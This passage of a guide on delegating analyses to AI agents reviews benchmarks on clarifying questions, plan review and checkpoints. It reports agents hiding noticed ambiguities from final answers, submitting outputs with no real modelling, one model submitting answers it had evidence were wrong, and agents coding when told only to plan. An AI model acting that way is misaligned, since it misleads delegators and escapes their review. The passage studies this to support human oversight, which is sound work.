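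The other 61 pairs left open the evaluation metric, the rule for scoring predictions. The twin mentions only "a standard evaluation procedure", so an agent may not know whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

Five agents tried each task in three versions: clear, ambiguous, and ambiguous with a chance to ask one question of under 50 words before building a model. A separate language model answered the question truthfully, but gave only the information the agent had literally asked for. The table gives the results for the prediction target, with scores from 0 to 1.

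| | Score, clear | Score, ambiguous | Score, one question | Wrong target, ambiguous | Wrong target, one question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 43% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 47% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 59% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 39% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 63% | 24% |

When the agents didn't ask a clarifying question, they committed to the wrong target on 39% to 63% of the ambiguous tasks. Choosing between two columns at random would produce roughly the same error rate, so the rate alone is weak evidence against them. Their more serious fault was that they didn't treat the choice as open when they reported the result. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the ambiguity in its working in 64% of runs, and GPT-5.4 in 30%, but no model invited the user to change the choice in more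 than 4% of its final answers.

"Silent" slightly overstates this. Depending on the model, between 12% and 75% of final answers did name the chosen target, but they presented it as a settled fact. Similarly, a report headed "Stores ranked by reported profit" names its measure, but a manager who doesn't know another measure exists has no reason to object.

Asking one question recovered 60% to 89% of the lost score. On the metric tasks, hiding the metric lowered scores by 0.04 to 0.09 points, and a question recovered nearly all of that (0.03 to 0.09). These figures are optimistic because real delegators answer late, vaguely or wrongly, although a real agent could ask more than once.

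In the metric tasks, when the metric was missing, 5% to 18% of runs optimised the wrong one, and 8% to 49% submitted something with no real modelling behind it, such as the same prediction for every case. Asking a question almost eliminated wrong metrics, but it sharply reduced submissions without real modelling only for Claude Haiku 4.5. For the other agents, the missing metric was probably not the main cause of those submissions.

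### Too many questions or too few

Stoisser and colleagues also varied the instructions about asking questions. A permissive prompt told agents they could ask one question or none. A conservative prompt told them to ask only if the instructions and data could not settle the matter, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. The ranges cover the five agents.

| | Asked on ambiguous tasks | Asked on clear tasks |
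|---|---|---|
| Target, permissive prompt | 94–100% | 51–100% |
| Target, conservative prompt | 33–96% | 0–8% |
| Metric, permissive prompt | 79–100% | 33–100% |
| Metric, conservative prompt | 0–70% | 0–5% |

On clear tasks, most of the questions were about style, points already covered in the instructions, or requests for modelling advice that was outside the answerer's role. Under the conservative prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing metric. A missing metric may be harder to notice because the agent can build a model without it.

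Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and prompt reliably asked for clarification on both tasks with an open target and tasks with an open metric. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the conservative prompt came fairly close, asking on 94% of the open-target tasks, 70% of the open-metric tasks and none of the clear ones. The other four models asked on at most 16% of the open-metric tasks.

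Pu and colleagues measured how much agents gain from asking questions and how many questions they need. They made 285 incomplete tasks by deleting one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks, then let agents question a simulated user who would discuss only the deleted details. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with external tools, five models solved 87% to 100% of the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. With details missing, they solved 39% to 47%, which rose to 65% to 78% when they could ask questions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but Claude needed fewer than half as many questions. On TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, the gains were only 4 to 7 points.

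The researchers then varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. The gain here is the increase in the average share of each task completed.

| What the prompt told the agent | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking, points |
|---|---|---|
| The user is waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| The user has other work but is available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Nothing about the user's time | 186 | 23.3 |
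| The user is very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure and assume minor details | 124 | 16.7 |

Going from 124 to 186 questions added 6.6 points, and the next 80 questions added only 2.3. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model on one benchmark, but it suggests that delegators lose more than they might expect by telling an agent not to disturb them and gain little by promising constant attention.

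The wording of the brief may matter too. In another test with Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues sometimes replaced a detail with a vague phrase instead of deleting it. They report that a phrase like "the file" often led the agent to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas an omission may be easier to notice. A manager who doesn't know which rent figures to use should write "rent: not known yet" rather than "the appropriate rent".

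### Gaps that show only in the files

An agent can't ask all its questions before starting work, because many gaps in the brief show only once it opens the files. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about database tasks with and without access to the database. It asked about 61% of the gaps when it had access, compared with 11% when it worked from the request alone.

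The benchmark has 300 tasks, half in software and half in querying databases. Trained annotators put three to five gaps into each task. A gap could be a missing value, a request with several readings, or a contradiction. One request, for example, asks for a count of "quick" pit stops but never defines quick. Only a person can close these gaps, whereas in TiGanEval the agent could discover every unstated requirement for itself. Reviewers rejected any gap whose answer the agent could find in its materials or an experienced developer could guess, such as the usual three retries after a failed connection. They also asked, as anyone delegating a task can, whether the result would be wrong or unusable without the answer, or would need only minor polish.

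Each agent had a tool for questioning a simulated person, who supplied the missing information if a question addressed a specific gap and otherwise called it irrelevant. The success rates count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Database: all information given | Database: agent must ask | Database: gaps asked about | Software: all information given | Software: agent must ask | Software: gaps asked about |
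|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues also tested, solved 32% of the software tasks and 27% of the database tasks. Across both sets, it asked about 53% of the gaps, and 53% of its questions addressed a gap.

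The fall in success makes agents look worse at asking questions than they are, because an agent must close every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of closing each of four gaps, it has a 14% chance of closing all four in one attempt and a 36% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, compared with the 39% Claude Opus 4.6 achieved. A delegator's brief may be more forgiving, but an agent can still ask several good questions and return the wrong answer because it left one gap open.

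Agents failed to ask for different reasons. GPT-5.4, asked to find mentorship badges, dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind, apparently without noticing a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed that something was wrong. In 20 database runs it pursued the wrong aim even though it could ask, and in 8 of those it submitted its answer despite having evidence that the answer was wrong. The agents in *Ambig-DS* similarly noted an ambiguity in their working but left it out of their answers.

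Training can make models better at asking about gaps in a brief. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with rewards for each question that addressed a gap and for the share of gaps covered by the end, and with penalties for irrelevant or repeated questions. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, though each test set had only 30 tasks.

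If an agent doesn't resolve a gap in the brief, the delegator has to notice and fill it. *π-Bench* (2026) measures how often that happens, using 100 tasks from five simulated users who leave some requirements unstated at first. The agent resolves a requirement by meeting it unasked, using files or earlier sessions, or by drawing it out with a focused question. Otherwise the simulated user supplies it. GPT-5.4 resolved 67% of the requirements and DeepSeek V3.2 resolved 53%. For the simulated researcher, DeepSeek V3.2 resolved only 29%, yet its work satisfied 67% of the checklist for the finished tasks. A good final result can therefore hide how much the user contributed, and it depends on the user knowing what is missing.

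### How quickly an answer loses its value

An answer that arrives after the agent has built half the analysis may come too late to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a study from the consulting firm PwC, measured this directly. They took 84 of the incomplete tasks from *LHAW* and proceeded as follows:

1. They ran each agent three times with the full brief and counted how many actions it took on average.
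2. They ran it with the incomplete brief and gave it nothing more.
3. They ran it with the incomplete brief and supplied the missing information after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number of actions. The information came as a casual message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent could not ask for it.
4. They made three attempts under every condition and recorded whether at least one succeeded.

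With three or four models per benchmark, this came to 6,048 runs. The last step uses pass@3, the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. This can overstate how well an agent will do in a single run. If every task is equally hard and attempts are independent, a pass@3 of 0.78 means that about 40% of single runs succeed, because 1 − (1 − 0.40)³ ≈ 0.78. If the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others, 78% of single runs succeed.

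The researchers started from a simple model of why delay should hurt. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the actions taken by time *t* that depended on the missing information. They call this commitment, and assume that the agent cannot undo such actions. The value of receiving the information at time *t* is then at most its value at the start multiplied by what is still uncommitted:

value(*t*) ≤ value(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*))

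If 80% of the agent's actions so far rested on a wrong guess, the answer is worth at most 20% of its initial value. Taken literally, the formula is too harsh, because when an agent's very first action depends on the missing information, *C* is already 1 and the answer is worthless, even though redoing one action takes almost no effort. It makes more sense to read *C* as the share of the whole job that the agent can no longer practically redo. An email sent to a landlord would count toward that share because the agent cannot take it back, unlike a spreadsheet it can recalculate. Gulati and colleagues did not measure *C*, but used the model to predict that information about the goal would lose value early, because everything else depends on it, and that information about inputs would lose value gradually.

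Goal information here means what to deliver, and input information means which file or data source to use. Each row of the table gives pass@3, and *n* is the number of combinations of task and model. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of software repairs.

| | *n* | Full brief | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
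| MCP-Atlas, inputs | 28 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, inputs | 24 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, inputs | 50 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the first row, goal information that arrived 10% of the way through a run helped almost as much as a full brief, but by 30% it had lost three quarters of its advantage. However, the drop from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of only five combinations out of 18. The MCP-Atlas runs were also very short, at 6 to 20 actions, so "10%" means after the first or second action. On TheAgentCompany, the agents failed so often even with a full brief that the timing of goal information made no visible difference.

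Gulati and colleagues overstate these results in their abstract. They write that clarification of any type after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking, but on SWE-Bench Pro, goal information at 90% still gave 0.71, against 0.46 without it. They also conclude that input information keeps its value until about halfway. Its curve is flatter on MCP-Atlas, but by 30% only 0.03 of the original 0.24 advantage remained, which is one combination out of 28. Inputs held up better on SWE-Bench Pro, but so did goals. In their results section, they write more cautiously that earlier is better and there is no sharp cutoff, which fits the data well.

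Late answers also waste work. On TheAgentCompany, when an answer came 10% of the way through a run, the agent would have skipped almost none of its earlier actions if it had started with the full brief. When the answer came 90% of the way through, it would have skipped 22% of them. Some of those actions may have been useful exploration, so the true waste is probably lower.

### When agents ask on their own

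Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks in which the agent decided whether and when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All three had been told that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it, so the questions were not strictly unprompted.

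Gulati and colleagues conclude that none of the models asked at the best time. But the early deadline for goal questions comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and these sessions used a different benchmark, which showed no such deadline. The asking rates also depend on the setting. Pu and colleagues used tasks from the same benchmark with somewhat different instructions, and found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. Newer models will behave differently again. A delegator can't safely assume that the brief was complete just because the agent asked no questions.

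### Asking for questions and assumptions in the brief

The evidence on when to ask is mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 missed most gaps when it could not look at the database, which suggests letting the agent explore before it asks. The MCP-Atlas result suggests settling the goal almost at once. The agent can do both if it reads first and asks before it builds anything, since reading the accounts commits it to very little. *Ambig-DS* used this order, letting agents inspect the data but not fit a model before they asked.

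The manager could add a paragraph like this to the lease brief:

> Before you calculate anything, read the accounts and the lease schedule. Then list the choices that my brief and the files leave open. In one message, ask me about each choice that could change a recommendation, and explain how it could. Make sensible assumptions about the rest. If I haven't replied by noon tomorrow, make assumptions about the choices you asked about too. Put all your assumptions at the top of the report, with the value at which each would change a recommendation.

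Asking for a list of open choices gives the agent something to produce even when it sees no need to ask a question. These experiments didn't test that wording, but the agents in *Ambig-DS* often noted an ambiguity while working, and nobody had asked them to report it.

One message with several numbered questions is easier on the manager than several interruptions. The benchmarks, however, favor asking about one gap at a time. In *HiL-Bench*, a question that covers several gaps gets an answer to only one, and in *LHAW* the most common fault a language-model judge found was packing several questions into one. This is a good reason to number the questions, so that the manager can see which ones she has answered.

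The noon deadline prevents a late reply from holding up the work, and the assumptions let the manager use that reply without running the analysis again. If she learns the next day that Store A's landlord wants 40,000 pounds more, she can compare that with the 30,000 in the report and let the lease lapse.

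## Reviewing the plan before work starts

The manager has answered the agent's questions, but she still doesn't know how it plans to do the analysis. An agent asks only about the gaps it notices. If it is confident that head-office overhead counts as a cost of keeping a store open, it has no reason to ask. Reviewing the plan before work starts lets her see that choice when she can still change it with one sentence.

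### From exploring to executing

A plan review has five stages.

1. The agent explores without acting. It reads the accounts, the lease schedule and the sales records, and may run small checks, such as whether every store has twelve months of figures. It changes nothing and calculates no results.
2. It writes the plan and sends it with any open questions, because an answer may change the method.
3. The delegator approves the plan, edits it or rejects it. Editing suits a wrong detail, such as the wrong year's accounts. If the agent has misunderstood the question, it is better to correct the brief and ask for a new plan, because most of the old one will rest on the misunderstanding.
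4. The agent carries out the approved plan.
5. It reports every departure from the plan, with the reason and the effect on the result.

For example, the agent could write: "I planned to estimate customer moves from loyalty-card records. Few of Store B's customers use a card, so I used distances between shops instead. I recommend letting B's lease lapse either way."

Restricting the agent's permissions during the planning stage is safer than relying on an instruction. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), some agents building browser games started coding even though they had been told only to plan. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their test of planning by withholding the editing tools until the agent had submitted a plan. The manager can similarly give the agent read-only access to the accounts while it plans.

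### What a reviewable plan contains

A plan such as "load the data, clean it, analyse store performance and write the report" would fit almost any analysis, so the manager cannot find a mistake in it. She needs to see the choices that could make the result wrong or useless.

| Part of the plan | Example from the lease analysis | What the manager asks |
|---|---|---|
| The question as the agent understands it | Which of the nine expiring leases to renew, and for three years or ten | Is this what the committee has to decide? |
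| Measure and comparison | The chain's yearly profit with the store open and with it closed | Would I choose the option that does better on this measure? |
| Data | Last year's accounts and the lease schedule, both read; loyalty-card records, not yet opened | Is anything missing, out of date or unread? |
| Assumptions | New rents equal last year's | Do I know that any of these are wrong? |
| Form of the result | A recommended option for each store, with the figure that would change it | Could the committee decide from this? |
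| Conditions for stopping and replanning | Loyalty cards cover less than half of a store's sales | Would I want to know this before the report arrives? |

A stopping condition works best when it names something the agent can easily check, such as "stop if cards cover less than half of a store's sales." "Stop if the data is poor" leaves the agent to decide what counts as poor, and it may decide that no data is poor enough to stop.

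### A plausible plan with one wrong line

Suppose the agent returns this plan:

> 1. Recommend which of the nine expiring leases the committee should renew, and whether for three years or ten.
> 2. Compare the chain's yearly profit with each store open and with it closed.
> 3. Count everything the accounts charge to a store, including its share of head office costs, as saved if it closes.
> 4. Use loyalty-card records to estimate the profit that would move to our other shops.
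> 5. Assume last year's rent, and report the rise that would change each recommendation.
> 6. Give the committee a single page with one option per store.
> 7. Stop and ask if a store's accounts cover less than a full year.

Most of the plan is good, because the agent has understood the decision, chosen a sensible comparison and remembered the customers who would move. But line 3 wrongly treats head-office overhead as money the chain would save. Closing Store A would lose the chain 30,000 pounds a year, but the plan would show a gain of 170,000, made up of the store's reported loss of 120,000 and another 50,000 won back. The plan would also overstate the gain from closing Store B as 90,000 instead of 50,000.

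The manager can catch this without being an accountant. She can ask whether each cost would stop if the store closed, and she knows head office would carry on as before. Her correction is one sentence: "Count only the costs that would stop if we closed the store."

She could easily have missed the same mistake if line 3 had said "use store profit from the management accounts". That wording is shorter and sounds more professional, but it doesn't show the choice she needs to check. When a plan uses a term such as "profit", "active customer" or "cost", the delegator should ask what it includes.

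### Whether people improve the plans they edit

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people catch mistakes like this. The study analysed data from 248 participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, who each completed six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo. The tasks were exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. All of them were simulated, so no real money moved.

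About half the participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the others had to accept it as written. Within each of these groups, about half could also correct each action as the agent worked. The four resulting groups had 60 to 64 people each.

All participants began with the same six plans. The researchers scored plans from 1 to 5, with 5 for a plan that covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. Three of the original plans scored 5. The currency plan scored 2 because one step contained two transactions. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it would skip one of them. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, and a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

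Where the two editing groups differ, the table gives a range for edited plans. The last four columns show how often the agent got the correct result.

| Task | Original plan score | Edited plan score | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
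| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing improved the currency plan but made the plans for repairs, alarms, flights and the trip worse, and average plan quality fell slightly. Editing also led to fewer correct results for the alarms, but its effect on average accuracy across the six tasks was too small to distinguish from chance.

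The drops from a score of 5 overstate the harm from editing, since a perfect plan cannot improve and any harmful edit lowers the average. The credit card and repair plans are better evidence because both had room to improve, yet the average edited version was no better than the original. Even on the currency task, where editing helped, at most 13% of participants ended with the correct result.

The participants' trust explains much of this. He et al. asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed ones. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan scoring 5 or distrusted one scoring lower. On average, trust was calibrated 50% or 51% of the time in every group. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have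 scored 50%.

Being able to edit the plans did not make people better judges, and for the alarms it made them worse. It also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and lowered people's confidence in the plans. Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. One participant found planning hard and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

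The agent succeeded more often with better plans. Its success rate was 1.8% when the plan scored 1 or 2, 59% at a score of 3 or 4, and about two thirds at a perfect 5. When a perfect plan failed, it was usually because the agent got a detail wrong or could not produce a valid action. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the request. Letting people intervene during execution raised the success rate on this task from 3–6% to 22–23%. He et al. conclude that involvement in execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning, although the trip was the only task where involvement in execution clearly improved results.

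Unlike the manager, these participants were carrying out invented tasks for small bonuses and had no private knowledge of what the tasks were for. The manager knows what the committee has to decide, so she is better placed to notice when a plan answers the wrong question. But the currency flaw came from a quirk of the software, and she might well miss a similar flaw.

The model is also several generations old. Newer agents should write better plans and carry them out more reliably, so the experiment's success rates are a poor guide to theirs. The findings on trust may be less dated, because they depend on how people react to a neatly organised plan. If newer agents write more convincing plans with fewer mistakes, reviewers might find the remaining mistakes harder to notice. He and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether this happens.

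### Planning by the agent alone

Liu and colleagues (2026) tested planning in newer models with TiGanEval, their benchmark of incomplete requests. In the planning phase, the agent could read files, replay records, run experiments and question the simulated owner. After saving a plan, it received the editing tools and new instructions to carry the plan out. Both phases shared the usual limit on turns and tool calls.

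The researchers compared this with one submission from the same models on the same 64 tasks, without a separate planning phase. The score is the share of requirements met.

| | Score without planning phase | Score with planning phase | Tasks completed without | Tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 41.6% | 45.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi-K3 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 66.3% | 55.0% | 16 | 14 |

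No model completed more tasks with planning, and two met far fewer requirements. Luna's small gain is probably due to chance, because Luna averaged 44.7% over three repeat runs without planning. DeepSeek's repeat runs averaged 64.8% and varied little, so its drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers did not repeat Kimi's runs.

Liu and colleagues read the runs and found that agents often stopped exploring too early, then wrote and carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. The researchers don't say how often this happened, so this explanation is plausible but not yet measured.

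The instructions for the second phase may have made things worse. They told the agent to make the edits in its plan and validate each one as planned, and didn't suggest that it might revise the plan. An agent without a separate planning phase can find a new requirement while testing its work and adjust its approach, but one told to follow a plan may be less likely to do so. No version of the test allowed replanning, so the results can't separate this effect from the effect of stopping early.

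No person reviewed these plans. The agent could ask the simulated owner questions, but the owner never saw the plan. The test therefore doesn't show whether a reviewer would have helped. A reviewer who shared the owner's partial understanding could not have supplied the missing requirements, but might have noticed that the agent had read only two of four sets of records and told it to read the others before planning. This is a good reason for a plan to list what the agent has and hasn't read.

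### When a specialist reviews the plan

Carbowitz and Kumar (2026), in *SPOQ*, report a large benefit from human review. SPOQ is their own method for dividing a software project among several agents, with checks on the plan before coding and on the code afterwards. They tested it with and without a person reviewing and refining the plan, on four benchmark projects covering a subscription web application, online shopping, real-time chat, and data and platform tools. In the version without plan review, the agents worked with no human input.

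| Average over four projects | Automatic | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per task | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Tests passed | 96.5% | 99.75% |
| Rounds of rework | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Code churn, in lines | 5.75 | 104.25 |

With human review, defects almost disappeared but there was far more rework, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a better plan and how much from the extra correction.

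Four projects are a small sample, and Carbowitz and Kumar were evaluating their own method. In describing the experiment, they don't say who the reviewer was, how long the review took, or whether the scorer knew which version had human help. They mention an evaluator with a fixed rubric, but not whether it was a person or a model.

The automatic version also performed unexpectedly badly, leaving 0.47 defects per task. In an earlier experiment on the same four projects, the full SPOQ method left 0.20, and agents working with no validation left 0.34. Compared with the earlier 0.20, human review would still look useful, but much less so.

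The researchers also interpret the security results inconsistently. In the earlier experiment, stronger checking found more security issues, which they took as evidence of better detection. Human review was associated with fewer issues in this experiment, and they concluded that the software was more secure. Either interpretation could be right, but we can't tell which from the counts alone.

A follow-up with a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, scored only the plans, which makes it more relevant to plan review, although it again covered only four projects. Human review increased the share of requirements covered from 88.75% to 95%. It also cut the average number of dependency errors, such as scheduling a task before the work it needs, from 1.25 to 0.75. The reviewer added cases the agent had overlooked and separated tasks it had bundled.

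Carbowitz and Kumar's results therefore point in the opposite direction to He and colleagues', but the two studies used different models, tasks, reviewers and forms of review. SPOQ assigns the review to a "human specialist", while the Prolific participants had only a short tutorial. People probably improve plans when they know something the agent doesn't, and damage them when they change things they don't understand, but this is a guess because neither study compared experts with novices.

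The manager knows which costs would continue after a closure, so she should correct line 3 of the plan. She may know much less about estimating customer moves from card records. If she doubts line 4, she can ask the agent to explain the method or compare it with another, which is safer than deleting a step because it looks unnecessary. The agent can then revise the whole plan and mark its changes, so the manager does not have to work out how her correction affects the other steps.

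How an agent presents its plan could make review easier. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) introduces a browser interface that displays each step of the plan as a card. The user can rewrite, reorder or delete steps and add constraints before the agent begins. In one demonstration, an agent planned to train an image-recognition model. In a text terminal, it asked the user to choose a software framework without showing the later steps. The browser version showed the entire plan first, and the user added instructions to save the model every ten rounds of training and keep the processor busy. The agent followed both instructions.

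This design is sensible because people can judge a choice better when they see its consequences. But Zhuang and colleagues offer three demonstrations and no user study. Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* could also edit the steps in the interface, and most still trusted flawed plans.

### Whether agents keep to the plan

Approving a plan does little good if the agent then departs from it. Bai and colleagues measured whether agents followed their plans when building games from scratch. Each agent received a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words, wrote its own plan and then worked for hours, typically making several hundred to over a thousand model calls. During long runs, the system repeatedly compressed the agent's earlier context, which gave the agent many chances to lose details.

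The researchers divided each run into quarters and sampled the agent's operations from each. A language model then judged goal retention and plan adherence. Goal retention was the share of operations that still served the task, including any changes approved during the run. Plan adherence was the share that followed the agent's original plan. The table gives the results for the largest games.

| | Goal retention, first quarter | Goal retention, last quarter | Plan adherence, first quarter | Plan adherence, last quarter |
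|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 96.2% | 100% | 98.6% |

These agents kept closely to their plans. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan more often near the end, but nearly all of that work still served the game, and it usually involved features approved after the plan was written. Kimi K3's low figure for the first quarter does not show that it forgot the game. Most of its violations over full runs broke instructions about how to work, such as by coding during the planning stage. Excluding these raises its full-run goal retention from 96.1% to 99.3%.

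Bai and colleagues counted single operations, whereas *OSWORLD 2.0* counted a whole run if it showed any drift or poor planning. This is partly why Bai and colleagues' figures look far better than those from *OSWORLD 2.0*, where 42% to 82% of runs, depending on the model, had such problems. At 96% retention, a run of 700 operations would still contain 28 that did not serve the goal. The models and tasks also differed, and a long specification probably makes an agent less likely to lose track of the goal.

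Judging one operation at a time can also miss local optimisation. If the lease agent gets stuck reconciling profit figures, a reviewer who sees one of those steps could reasonably say that it serves the lease decision, even though the agent has taken too many of them. An agent could therefore score high on Bai and colleagues' measure while spending its time badly.

An agent can keep to its plan and still build a weaker game. Kimi K3 stayed on task almost as well as the two GPT models, but won only 27% of its comparisons when people played pairs of games and chose the better one. The researchers attribute this to how the agents tested their work. Kimi relied heavily on code checks that never displayed the game, while the preferred agents tested mostly on full builds and in the browser.

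Recent agents can follow a plan through a very long run. However, the agents wrote these plans themselves, in a pipeline with no human approval. An agent might treat a plan differently after a manager edits it, particularly if her edit conflicts with its preferred method. The measurements also do not cover whether the agents told anyone when they departed from the plan. The manager should therefore ask for a list of departures in the final report and check the lines she corrected. In the lease analysis, she would open the calculation for Store A and confirm that the 200,000 pounds of overhead is gone.

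### What only the data will reveal

Even a careful reviewer cannot find a problem that nobody knows about yet. Suppose the manager corrects line 3 and approves the plan. Halfway through the work, the agent finds that last year's costs for Store B include 60,000 pounds for a new roof. Without that bill, the store would have contributed 40,000 instead of losing 20,000. Closing it would recover only 30,000 from customers who moved to the chain's other shops. The recommendation for Store B therefore changes, because in a normal year the chain would be 10,000 better off keeping it.

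The agent could have found the roof bill by exploring longer before writing the plan. But if it examines every account in that much detail, it will have done much of the analysis before the manager approves the method. If it stops exploring too soon, as Liu and colleagues' agents often did, it will base its plan on data it has barely examined.

As a compromise, the agent could run a small trial, applying its draft plan to Stores A and B and sending the manager the plan with both results. He et al. suggest something similar for everyday tasks, though they did not test it. The agent would first go through the whole job in a simulation, and a person would then decide whether to revise the plan. In the lease analysis, the trial could reveal the roof bill early, but it would miss a similar bill at any of the other seven stores.

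Showing results before approval also carries a risk. A manager who has long wanted to close Store A might reject a sound measure because it favours keeping the store. She can reduce this risk by waiting to see the trial results until she has approved the measure and the rule for letting a lease lapse. After the trial, she and the agent can still correct the data and the assumptions.

Stopping conditions help with surprises that someone can foresee in general terms. "Stop if a store has a cost above 20,000 pounds that did not appear the year before" would catch the roof bill even if nobody knew about the roof. After stopping, the agent should report the unusual cost to the manager and let her decide whether to adjust it, because the brief fixes last year's accounts as the source.

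For other surprises, the plan needs a broader condition, such as "stop if you find something this plan did not allow for and it could change a recommendation". This works only if the agent notices the problem. If the agent treats the roof bill as an ordinary running cost, it will follow the approved plan and recommend closing a store that the chain should keep.

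## Placing checkpoints during the work

A checkpoint can catch a surprise such as Store B's roof bill even if the agent has noticed nothing unusual. The agent pauses at an agreed point and shows the manager its work so far, and she may remember that the store had a new roof last year.

Each checkpoint takes some of the user's time and may delay the work, so she has to decide how many are worth having, where to put them, and what she wants to see at each one.

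### Four places to pause

The best places for checkpoints are where one kind of choice is finished and a lot of later work is about to depend on it. Most analyses have four such points.

| Pause | What could be wrong | What the agent shows | What the manager asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After framing | The question or the measure | The decision, the options and the measure, in plain words | Is this what the committee has to decide? |
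| After the data are assembled | Missing, swapped or unusual figures | One row per store, with costs beside the previous year's, and a list of gaps | Do these look like the stores I know? |
| After first results | The method, or an assumption that drives the answer | The full calculation for two or three stores | Do I believe every line? |
| Before the conclusions are written | Claims that go beyond the results | A one-line recommendation per store, with the evidence against it | Could I defend this to the committee? |

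The plan review usually serves as the first checkpoint. The manager needs to review the framing again only if something the agent reads later changes it. For example, the agent might find in the lease schedule that one landlord will renew two of the stores only as a pair, so the committee has to decide on them together.

The second pause lets the manager catch mistakes while they are still easy to see. If the agent has swapped the overheads of Stores A and B, the data table will show 200,000 pounds beside Store B and 40,000 beside Store A. A manager who knows that Store A is much larger would probably question that, and the agent would have only one table to fix. The roof bill would stand out there too.

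At the third pause, a full calculation for a few stores is more useful than results for all nine. For Store A, the agent would show every line between the reported loss of 120,000 and the 30,000 that closing would cost the chain, so the manager can compare each line with what she knows. Sensible choices are the stores where the answer is close, plus one she knows well. If a result surprises her, she should look for a wrong figure or assumption before she reconsiders the measure, because she approved the measure before she knew which stores it would favour.

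By the fourth pause, the agent has listed its recommendations but has not yet written the report. Changing a line in the list is easy, but an agent revising a finished report can damage parts that were already right.

### What to show at a pause

An agent's activity log is poorly suited to review because it may run to hundreds of steps, most of them correct and few of them informative. *InterDeepResearch* (2026), a design for research agents that people can steer, sets goals that also suit checkpoints. Users should see overall progress first, with details available when they want them, and be able to trace any conclusion back to its evidence.

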